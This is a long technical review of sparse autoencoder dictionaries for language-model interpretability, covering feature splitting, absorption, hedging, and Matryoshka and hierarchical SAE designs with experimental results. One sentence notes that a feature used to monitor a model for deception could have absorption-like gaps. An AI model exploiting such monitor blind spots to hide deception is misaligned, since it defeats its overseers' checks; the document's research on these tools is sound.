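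A lower training loss therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has better features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which 1,000 randomly constructed features achieve a lower loss than the best possible pair.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a stricter criterion, the total length of the description. Suppose two properties, A and B, sometimes occur together. Adding a third feature for "A and B" always reduces the number of active features, but it also enlarges the dictionary, so specifying which feature is active takes more information. The extra feature shortens the total description only if A and B occur together often enough.

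### Separating new features from refined ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the idea that a large enough SAE finds the true features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error was 2.72 for the smallest SAE and 1.14 for the largest, while the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44.

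Their first method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the feature supplied something the smaller SAE was missing. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that content, and the combined SAE adds it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers instead compared each feature's direction with the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, features that scored below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above it tended to increase it. The researchers called the first group novel features and the second group reconstruction features.

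When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (about 43%) were novel. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One novel feature responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs that activate this feature, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

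Reconstruction features have to replace features in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers linked features with similar directions across the two dictionaries and swapped whole groups at a time. On average, these swaps reduced the number of active features. The researchers first added the novel features and then swapped the groups, moving step by step from the 768-feature SAE to one with 12,288. The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, but there the best threshold for separating novel from reconstruction features was 0.4 rather than 0.7. The share of features that count as novel therefore depends on a threshold that has to be set separately for each model.

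These results show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. If a concept has no feature of its own in a small dictionary, a broader feature may cover it, or the dictionary may not represent it at all.

### Features that combine several parents

Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller one. Ordinary splitting, in which one parent has several children, doesn't explain this. Leask and colleagues use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes to illustrate what may be happening. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so describing a blue square would take two features. A dictionary with nine features could have one for every combination, so the same description would take only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, even if colour and shape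 are unrelated.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first SAE's features. The meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of a few meta-features. For the 49,152-feature GPT-2 SAE, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-features, about four of which were active for each original feature.

The feature for rugby, for example, broke down into meta-features for sports activities, words starting with "R", references to Ireland, sports leagues, and activities and actions. The decomposition mixes general categories, such as sports, with associations, such as Ireland, and even spelling.

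The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini match descriptions of meta-features to the feature they came from. It chose correctly among five options 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. However, the four wrong options were random features, so a rough resemblance may often have been enough to pick the right one. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It also has a sparsity constraint, so its meta-features may not be atomic either.

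Comparing the meta-features with ordinary features gives better evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations of smaller dictionaries' features. The meta-features resembled the features of a GPT-2 SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-features' directions with the closest ones from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

A child feature can thus be a narrower case of one parent, like digits in base64, or a compound of several, like "blue square". Splitting base64 revealed a distinction that was missing from the smaller dictionary, but the nine colour-shape features add no distinctions to those the original six could make. They also make some tasks harder. Finding every blue object now requires three features, and changing only an object's colour means switching off one compound and switching on another.

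Testing features one at a time can miss concepts that are spread across several features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares each feature's direction with the weights of attention heads to see what the feature does in the network. If several features share a concept, each gives a weaker signal than a single feature for the whole concept would.

### Is there a right dictionary size?

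Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used a single GPT-2 feature to predict a property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied across eight datasets. Larger dictionaries generally did worse in another test, which removed one concept while trying to leave others intact. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared three dictionary sizes for networks that outline structures in medical images and preferred the middle one. The smallest produced broad, mixed features, and the largest had many features that never activated.

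The strongest argument for a preferred level comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of atomic features, which occur in every combination and with independently varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features at a time. A dictionary shorter than the atomic list needs at least 2K active features for some inputs.

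The colour-shape example, in which a dictionary of nine compounds needed only one active feature instead of two, doesn't contradict this because it doesn't meet the assumptions. No object in it is both red and blue, and a single "blue square" feature is exact only if blueness and squareness always have the same relative strength. So whether a larger dictionary should contain compounds depends partly on how freely concepts vary in the network's activations, which has to be measured.

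The theory also predicts that a lost parent feature will return if the dictionary keeps growing. Suppose the atomic features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, an SAE learns something close to "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three atomic features.

Peng and colleagues saw this pattern in SAEs for an embedding model from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The table shows how often the feature that best matches "begins with a" was active for three kinds of example.

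| Dictionary size | Begins with "ab" | Begins with "ap" | Begins with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The two smaller SAEs could use 32 features at a time and the largest could use 128. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit as the largest, the dip disappeared. So the parent feature may have been lost because the limit on active features was too tight, rather than because of the dictionary's size. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching experiments grew 128-fold with almost no increase in the number of active features, so those experiments can't separate the two explanations.

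Many features also survived increases in size. In both embedding models that Peng and colleagues tested, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is not very strict. The combined "punctuation and comma" direction described earlier has a similarity of 0.71 with "punctuation", so it could count as a match even though the general feature has gone. A second measure, which compares when features are active, is less open to this problem. By that measure, 60% of the features persisted in one model and 66% in the other.

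Results from other networks are mixed. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studied transformers that process molecules. In early layers, over 80% of a smaller dictionary's features had close matches in a larger one, but the result varied with depth. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a toy task with a known number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. With a very strong penalty, the features disappeared.

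A preferred set of features should also be reproducible at a fixed dictionary size. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formally requires separate training runs on unlimited data to give approximately the same dictionary and feature values, apart from the features' order and sign. In practice, agreement varies widely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93% of features matched between runs of an SAE with only 15 features. For large SAEs, it cites a figure of about 30% from earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose.

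It is still unclear which of the two views is right. Parent features can return after they split, so splitting alone doesn't show that general features are gone for good. But the evidence for atomic features comes from embedding models, and researchers have not yet shown that the same features appear in the intermediate layers of a model that generates text. For now, anyone using an SAE on such a model has good reason to check whether a finding holds at more than one dictionary size and more than one limit on active features.

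### Do the features for one input form a stable set?

Researchers often treat the features active on an input as a list of its properties. If that is right, adding a compatible property should lengthen the list without removing much from it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should mostly stay active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by putting up to five adjectives before a noun in "This is a …", using 200 such sequences.

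The researchers recorded which features were active at the noun, first alone and then with the adjectives, and measured the share of the original features that stopped being active. If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 20 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 40%. Typical losses were between 20% and 60%. They grew as the researchers added adjectives, and were often larger in deeper layers. The first adjective usually caused the largest change.

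SAEs don't have to behave this way. Bolik and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known, independent features. When the dictionary was large enough, the set of features for a pair was usually close to the two separate sets combined.

The researchers considered several explanations for the losses in real models. The GPT-2 SAEs always keep the same number of features active, so any new feature must displace an old one, but the Gemma SAEs have no fixed number and still lost many features. Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the content of a general one, may also contribute. But the Gemma SAEs have a design meant to reduce it, and their losses followed trends similar to those in the other SAEs. Random disturbances produced comparable losses in some layers but didn't reproduce the pattern across layers.

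The network's own activation at "shovel" also changes when "yellow" comes before it, because attention carries information from one word to the next. Some of the loss may therefore reflect a real change in the network. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, and most of these had fallen to just below their activation threshold at the noun. A feature's absence from the list is thus weak evidence that the network has discarded the concept.

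The study covers two dictionary sizes for most of its models, including 16,000 and 262,000 features for Gemma, and finds substantial losses at both. However, it compares different sentences within one SAE, rather than the features that two SAEs of different sizes use for the same sentence, so it leaves open whether those two sets of features are comparable.

Two dictionaries can describe the same content without sharing any features, so counting shared features wouldn't settle the question. One dictionary might describe an object with "blue" and "square", and another with "blue square". A fair comparison would first require matching the groups of features that correspond, as stitching does. The 70% persistence figure doesn't settle the question either, because it counts entries in a dictionary rather than features active on a particular input. Frequently active features were more likely to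 persist, so the overlap for a typical input could be higher than 70%.

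## Why can a general feature be inactive when one of its special cases is present?

A larger dictionary can replace a general feature with narrower ones, or it can keep the general feature but have it activate for most of its special cases rather than all of them. Researchers call the second outcome absorption, because a narrower feature has taken over content that the general feature should have supplied.

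### A feature for S that misses "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports the best-known example, found in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 59 are active at a time. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It is active on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but on "short" it is inactive and feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead.

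Gemma still represents the first letter of "short" and can output it when prompted. The researchers used a probe to find the direction in the activations that best separates S words from other words. Feature 6510 has a cosine similarity of 0.52 with this direction, while feature 1085 has only 0.12. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

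Gemma also relies on that contribution. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than doing the same to any other feature. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.

The texts that activate feature 6510 most strongly would suggest the label "starts with S", but they couldn't show the exception because they only include cases where the feature is active. Someone who trusted the label would see that the feature is inactive on "short" and conclude that the word doesn't start with S, or that the network hadn't detected its first letter. The inclusion test for general and specific concepts would go wrong in the same way, since "short" would appear not to be a case of "starts with S".

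The user would also expect switching off feature 6510 to remove the network's information that a word starts with S, but the feature is already inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues tried a similar edit on many words, turning off the feature for each word's first letter and turning on the feature for a different letter. In the best cases, this shifted the model's answers substantially on average, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. A feature that someone uses to monitor a model for deception could have similar gaps, which would matter more than gaps in spelling.

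Ordinary splitting causes less trouble. In another Gemma SAE, one feature responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and another to words that start with a capital "L". Combining the two recovers the general concept. Repairing feature 6510 would require finding every feature that has absorbed part of "starts with S", and their labels would describe particular words rather than letters.

### Why sparsity training produces the gap

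Suppose a network represents a parent concept and a child concept with the orthogonal unit vectors f₁ and f₂. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is f₁, f₁ + f₂ or zero. An SAE has one feature for each concept, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's content the child feature takes over.

| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
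| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

If δ is 0, each feature corresponds to one concept. If δ is 1, the parent's encoder fully subtracts the child's content, and the child's decoder adds the missing parent content back.

When the parent occurs alone, the parent feature has the value 1 and the child feature 0, so the SAE reconstructs f₁ exactly. When both concepts occur, the parent feature has the value 1 − δ and the child feature 1. The reconstruction is then

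(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is also exact. Reconstruction error is therefore zero for every δ and gives training no reason to prefer one value over another.

The sparsity penalty does. The feature values add up to 1 when the parent occurs alone and to 2 − δ when both concepts occur. If the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 20%, the expected penalty is

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (2 − δ) = 0.7 − 0.2δ.

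It falls from 0.7 without absorption to 0.5 with full absorption. Training therefore favours δ = 1, where the parent feature is inactive whenever the child is present. Chanin and colleagues prove that the same holds for any frequencies, as long as the child sometimes occurs.

In this derivation the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ increases. If an SAE fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1, as many do, the total on joint inputs falls only to about 1.41, as in the punctuation example, which still favours full absorption. In a toy test with twelve concepts, an SAE that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their values also showed clear absorption. (If the concepts vary in strength, the parent feature may stay weakly active instead of switching off.)

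The derivation compares the losses of possible SAEs, and training may not find the one with the lowest loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations built from 256 known concepts, some of them in parent-child pairs. No SAE recovered all the concepts, and none had a feature that cleanly merged two of them, as a fully absorbing child feature would. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but most features pointed well away from the true directions, and the share of features active at once was 10 to 28 times too high. In one setting, doubling the training time made almost no difference.

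The results were much the same when no concepts were paired, so these SAEs failed for some reason other than hierarchy. Absorption could still be common in SAEs that work better. The results show that the derivation can't establish how common absorption is in practice, so researchers have to measure it.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because anyone can check a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete the same way, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They used these probes as the reference for the SAE's features. If the probe detects an initial S in an activation but the SAE's S feature is inactive, the feature failed to detect information that was available.

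Their measure has three steps:

1. Find the letter's main features. Start with the feature that best predicts the letter, and add another only if it improves the prediction by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This step allows for ordinary splits, such as capital and lowercase L.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are inactive.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active feature were zero. Count the word as a case of absorption if the most important feature points at least slightly along the probe's direction and clearly outweighs every other feature.

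The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers applied this to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. No SAE's letter features matched the probe's accuracy. Absorption was more common in the larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

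Jakub Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, repeated the first-letter measurement on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features at layer 12. The mean absorption rate was 3.2%. The rate was 12.7% for an SAE with an average of 22 active features and 1.0% for one with an average of 445. Allowing more active features thus reduces absorption, but in the 2024 study, SAEs with many active features tended to have letter features that were also active on many words starting with other letters.

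These rates are probably too low, because the measure counts only cases where one feature has clearly taken over and the main features are completely inactive. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the network has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer, so changing the activation at the original word has little effect.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, avoids these limits by dropping the causal step. It measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. This works at every layer and can detect absorption that several features share.

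The two measures can give different results. Dvořák applied both to capitalised words. The newer measure detected absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for a random direction. The causal measure detected none among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none among 273 in Gemma 2 9B, although the larger model identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several features, so one feature can dominate the measurement without the model depending on it. Capitalisation was the only property besides spelling with enough data to test, and the 12% comes from 130 tokens. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model uses every absorbing feature the newer measure detects.

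### When one feature replaces a whole family

In September 2026, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues derived a threshold in *HiPACE* for a related outcome that they also call absorption. Here the parent concept keeps its feature and the child concepts lose theirs, so a single "fruit" feature represents "apple", "banana" and "pear". This is nearly the reverse of the "short" example, and they note that their theorem doesn't predict the kind of absorption the 2024 study measured.

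Each artificial activation combines concepts from a family of K children. Child i is the vector v + αrᵢ, where v is a parent direction shared by all the children and rᵢ is the child's own direction. These directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. When α is small, the children are very similar. Each child occurs independently with the same probability, and the activation is the sum of those that occur. If only apple and pear occur, for example, it is 2v + α(r_apple + r_pear).

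Suppose k children occur and every active feature costs λ, whatever its value. An SAE with a feature for each child reconstructs the activation exactly, at a cost of λk. An SAE with only a parent feature pays λ once but loses what distinguishes the children, which adds an error of α²k. The parent feature is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 when two children occur together and about 0.31 when five do. If only one child occurs, the parent feature is never the better choice, because both SAEs use one active feature and only the child feature reconstructs the input exactly. The formula therefore applies to inputs that contain several members of a family at once, such as a list of fruit.

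Zhang and colleagues checked the formula for 30 combinations of K and α, with 20,000 artificial activations for each. They calculated both losses for every activation and recorded the λ at which the parent feature gave the lower loss for half of the activations containing at least two children. This λ was always within 5.3% of the prediction. The test is easy to pass because it compares the same two losses that were used to derive the formula. It mainly confirms that the formula can use the most common number of active children in place of the whole range.

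Training real SAEs on the artificial data was a harder test. These SAEs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing each one, so the researchers looked for the limit at which the switch occurred. In 12 of 16 settings, that limit was within one feature of the prediction. The four misses all involved families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's own directions, a mixture the formula doesn't cover.

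The evidence from a language model is weaker. The researchers specified a test in advance on 50 families of nouns, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Pythia-160m, a small open model. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated threshold and how often the same feature was the most active one across the family's members. The correlation was +0.41, largely because their measure depended on family size.

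They then developed a new measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children. On families they had set aside, it gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction. But they designed this measure after the first failed and used a different version at each layer, so it needs testing on other models.

### Feature hedging

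A dictionary that is too small has a different problem. Suppose the parent again occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 20%, but the SAE has room for only one feature. For simplicity, the feature uses the same direction to encode and decode, and there is no sparsity penalty.

A pure parent feature reconstructs f₁ perfectly when the parent occurs alone. When both concepts occur, it misses f₂, for an error of 1, so its average error is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A feature that points along 2f₁ + f₂ reconstructs f₁ as 0.8f₁ + 0.4f₂, and f₁ + f₂ as 1.2f₁ + 0.6f₂. Each reconstruction has an error of 0.2, so the average error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Training therefore favors the mixed feature over the pure one.

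In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this fault and demonstrated it in SAEs with a single feature. When the child was present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help. The child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the feature active more often.

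Hedging, in which an SAE with too few features mixes concepts together, can also occur without a hierarchy. When two concepts tended not to occur together, an SAE with one feature learned one concept plus a negative component of the other, but when the concepts were independent, the feature represented only one of them. Adding a second feature let the SAE recover both concepts in the correlated cases, which confirms that the shortage of features caused the mixing.

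A hedged feature is misleading even though it has no gaps. If a "dog" feature includes part of the "labrador" feature, it responds more strongly to labradors than to other dogs, and turning it up to make a model write about dogs also pushes the model towards labradors.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to an existing SAE and continued training it. They also trained a copy without the added features on the same text. If the old features had included content from missing ones, they should lose that content once the new features could represent it. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, beyond the shift expected for random directions.

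In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features tested on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features or fewer, but even the largest dictionary showed some. In a separate case, one feature was added to an SAE with 8,192, and it learned to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of this content responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. It had apparently been covering both the general case and this common special case.

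### Why curing one fault can worsen the other

A larger SAE dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Matryoshka training reduces absorption by making a small group of general features reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, but it increases hedging because that group is in effect a narrow SAE.

Raising the number of active features to reduce absorption can make features mix concepts if it goes too far, and nobody knows the correct number for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested the effect of this number on artificial data with correlated concepts. In a small example where two concepts were active on average, an SAE with an average of 1.8 active features mixed correlated concepts. In a larger example with 50 concepts, an SAE with the correct average learned the concepts exactly, but averages that were too low or too high produced mixtures.

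Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. In a toy example with one parent and three equally common children, Chanin and colleagues made the two effects nearly cancel by adjusting how much weight the training loss gave to reconstructing activations with the parent feature alone. The SAE then recovered all four concepts almost perfectly.

The cancellation worked less well when the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs. Even at the best setting found, the parent feature still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly too weak when the rarest one was present. Real concepts also have special cases that occur at very different frequencies, so a single setting is unlikely to remove both faults from a whole dictionary.

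## How are dictionaries trained to hold general and specific features together?

An ordinary SAE's dictionary is a flat list. Nothing in the training objective marks "punctuation" as more general than "comma", so training can merge the two features or let one take over from the other. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by building a hierarchy into the training objective, the dictionary's structure or the way the SAE picks features. Some of these designs rely on a claim about how networks arrange general and specific concepts.

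### Parents and children at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argued that a language model represents a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement:

bird = animal + (what distinguishes birds from other animals)

The direction that refines "animal" into "bird" should be at right angles to the "animal" direction. Otherwise, changing "bird" to "fish" would also change how likely the model is to mention an animal at all. The members of a category form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for birds, fish and mammals.

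Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. A model has an unembedding vector for each token, which it uses to score that token as the next piece of text. The researchers estimated a vector for each concept from the unembedding vectors of its words, and found that child and parent vectors were related roughly as predicted.

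Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. They found the same shapes for categories made of random words, and the same right angles in random, untrained vectors.

This can happen with simple averages. Suppose "robin", "owl", "trout" and "salmon" have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, so that no two animals are more alike than any other two. The average for "animal" is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average for "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0). Their difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly at right angles to "animal", but only because the bird words are also animal words. Comparing "bird" with a wrong parent, such as "plant", doesn't expose the problem. Subtracting an unrelated "plant" vector from "bird" leaves a negative amount of "plant", so the right angle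 disappears whether or not the vectors are meaningful. Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, which weakens the effect of the shared words but doesn't remove it.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 2B and found that the angles were close to, but not exactly, right angles. They got the same pattern from artificial word vectors based only on how often words appear near each other.

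Their other test gives stronger evidence. They sampled trees of 15 related nouns from WordNet and calculated which contrasts should account for most of the variation between the words' vectors, assuming that closely related words occur together more often. After a component that all the words share, the largest contrast should separate the main branches, such as animals and plants, and smaller ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's vectors matched these predictions much better than the same vectors shuffled among the words. Random vectors couldn't pass this test, because shuffling them would make no difference. Trained models therefore arrange words hierarchically, although Nava and Wyart attribute this to word statistics rather than to a need to change one concept without disturbing another.

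All this evidence comes from the vectors a model uses at its output, whereas most SAEs work on activations in earlier layers. The method also covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, note that this excludes the baseball player "Babe Ruth". They instead look for a linear map from a child's representation in one layer to its parent's in a later layer. Such a map can exist without any right angles, so an SAE design that assumes right angles relies on an approximation that researchers have mainly checked elsewhere in the network.

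### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, don't need this assumption. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues, who introduced them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and chose several cut-off points. The features before each cut-off must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

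loss = sum over cut-offs m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x is the activation and x̂ₘ is its reconstruction from the first m features. A further term discourages features from going unused. The SAE encodes each activation only once, so every reconstruction uses the same feature values.

Suppose a dictionary has two levels. The first contains only "punctuation", with direction (1, 0, 0). The second adds "comma", with direction (0, 1, 0), and "question mark", with direction (0, 0, 1). The activation at a comma is (2, 1, 0).

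The encoder gives "punctuation" the value 2, "comma" the value 1 and "question mark" the value 0. The first level's reconstruction is (2, 0, 0), which misses the comma-specific part and has an error of 1. The full dictionary reconstructs the input, (2, 1, 0), exactly, so its error is 0 and the total loss is 1 + 0 = 1.

If the comma feature absorbed the "punctuation" feature, it would point along (2, 1, 0) and supply the whole activation. "Punctuation" would stay inactive, so the first level would reconstruct nothing.

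| | "Punctuation" stays active | "Comma" takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| First-level error | 1 | 5 |
| Full-dictionary error | 0 | 0 |
| Matryoshka loss | 1 | 5 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the error of the full dictionary, so nothing offsets the pressure to use fewer active features. The Matryoshka loss favours keeping "punctuation" active, as long as the penalty for using a second feature is small enough. But it also favours hedging, which here means tilting the punctuation feature towards commas to reduce the first level's remaining error of 1.

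Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared the Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs from SAEBench, trained on the same data in the same order. The table gives results at an average of 40 active features. Both the comparison SAE, BatchTopK, and the Matryoshka SAEs keep the largest feature values across a whole batch of activations.

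| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

(These absorption rates aren't comparable with the 3.2% average reported earlier for Gemma Scope, which came from smaller dictionaries of another design.)

The slightly worse reconstruction often had little effect on Gemma's output. When the researchers replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions, its next-token predictions got worse by about the same amount with either kind of SAE, especially when many features were active.

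The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender correlated with profession, then removed the SAE features for gender. If those features contain only gender, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. It improved more with Matryoshka SAEs than with any of the other designs. On models that play chess and Othello, however, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse when many features were active.

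Training with five levels took about 50% longer. With three levels, the reconstructions preserved Gemma's predictions better than with five, but absorption increased. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions preserved the predictions less well and the features were less interpretable. Giving the small inner levels less weight made the results more like those of an ordinary SAE.

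Google DeepMind has since used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, so many researchers now work with dictionaries of this kind. They can see from the ordering which features had to work in a smaller dictionary, but not which general feature is the parent of a specific one. For example, "comma" comes after "punctuation", but also after every other first-level feature.

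### A small dictionary behind each general feature

The hierarchical SAE that Muchane and colleagues designed makes the link explicit. Each general feature has its own small dictionary of sub-features, which the SAE consults only when the general feature is active. One version works as follows:

1. A top-level SAE encodes the activation and keeps its 32 largest feature values.
2. For each of these features, a learned matrix reduces the activation to four numbers.
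3. The feature's own dictionary encodes the four numbers and keeps only the strongest of its 16 sub-features.
4. A second matrix turns the result back into a vector of full size, and the SAE adds it to the general feature's contribution.

The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed. "Corgi" is the "dog" direction plus a refinement from a small space reserved for dogs, and choosing one sub-feature corresponds to choosing one corner of the shape. But the matrices can learn any small space, so the refinement need not be at right angles to the parent.

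The main part of the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 × ‖x − x̂_top‖²,

where x̂ is the full reconstruction and x̂_top uses only the general features. The second term resembles a Matryoshka cut-off with a tenth of the usual weight. Without it, the general features could become mere switches for their dictionaries. Two smaller terms discourage overlap between general features and penalise large feature values.

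A general feature must be active whenever one of its sub-features is active, which rules out one form of absorption. But the top level is still an ordinary SAE, so if it has a separate feature for the word "short", that feature can still absorb content from the "starts with S" feature.

Muchane and colleagues trained the SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages, and compared them with flat SAEs that also keep a fixed number of features. A version with 64 sub-features per general feature reconstructed activations about as well as a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation. Absorption on SAEBench's first-letter test was lower than in the flat SAEs and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

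Another test measured whether translations of a sentence activate the same features. A separate model translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and the eight strongest features at the end of each version were compared. With the hierarchical SAE, an average of 8.4 features appeared in only one of the English and French lists, compared with 9.8 with the flat SAE. About half of the features in the two lists therefore still differed, but the hierarchical SAE had fewer mismatches than the flat one for every pair of languages.

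The extra features need very little computation but a lot of storage. With 16,384 general features and 2,304 numbers per activation, encoding the top level takes about 38 million multiplications. The small dictionaries contain 262,144 sub-features in total, but using the 32 active dictionaries adds only about 0.6 million multiplications. The small dictionaries and their matrices hold about four times as many weights as the top level.

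It is less clear that the sub-features are special cases of their parents. A "marriage" feature has sub-features for marriage, engagement and divorce, and a "Bay Area" feature has one for Stanford, but divorce isn't a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area, not a kind of it. The architecture allows a sub-feature to be active only when its parent is, so this pattern of activity is no evidence that one concept is a special case of the other.

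### Explaining what is left over

Ordinary SAEs measure all their features against the original activation at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this encoder with matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. Their SAE, called MP-SAE, chooses features one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
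2. Find the feature whose direction best matches the residual.
3. Give that feature a value equal to the match, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the SAE has taken a set number of steps.

Training adjusts the directions to reduce the final reconstruction error.

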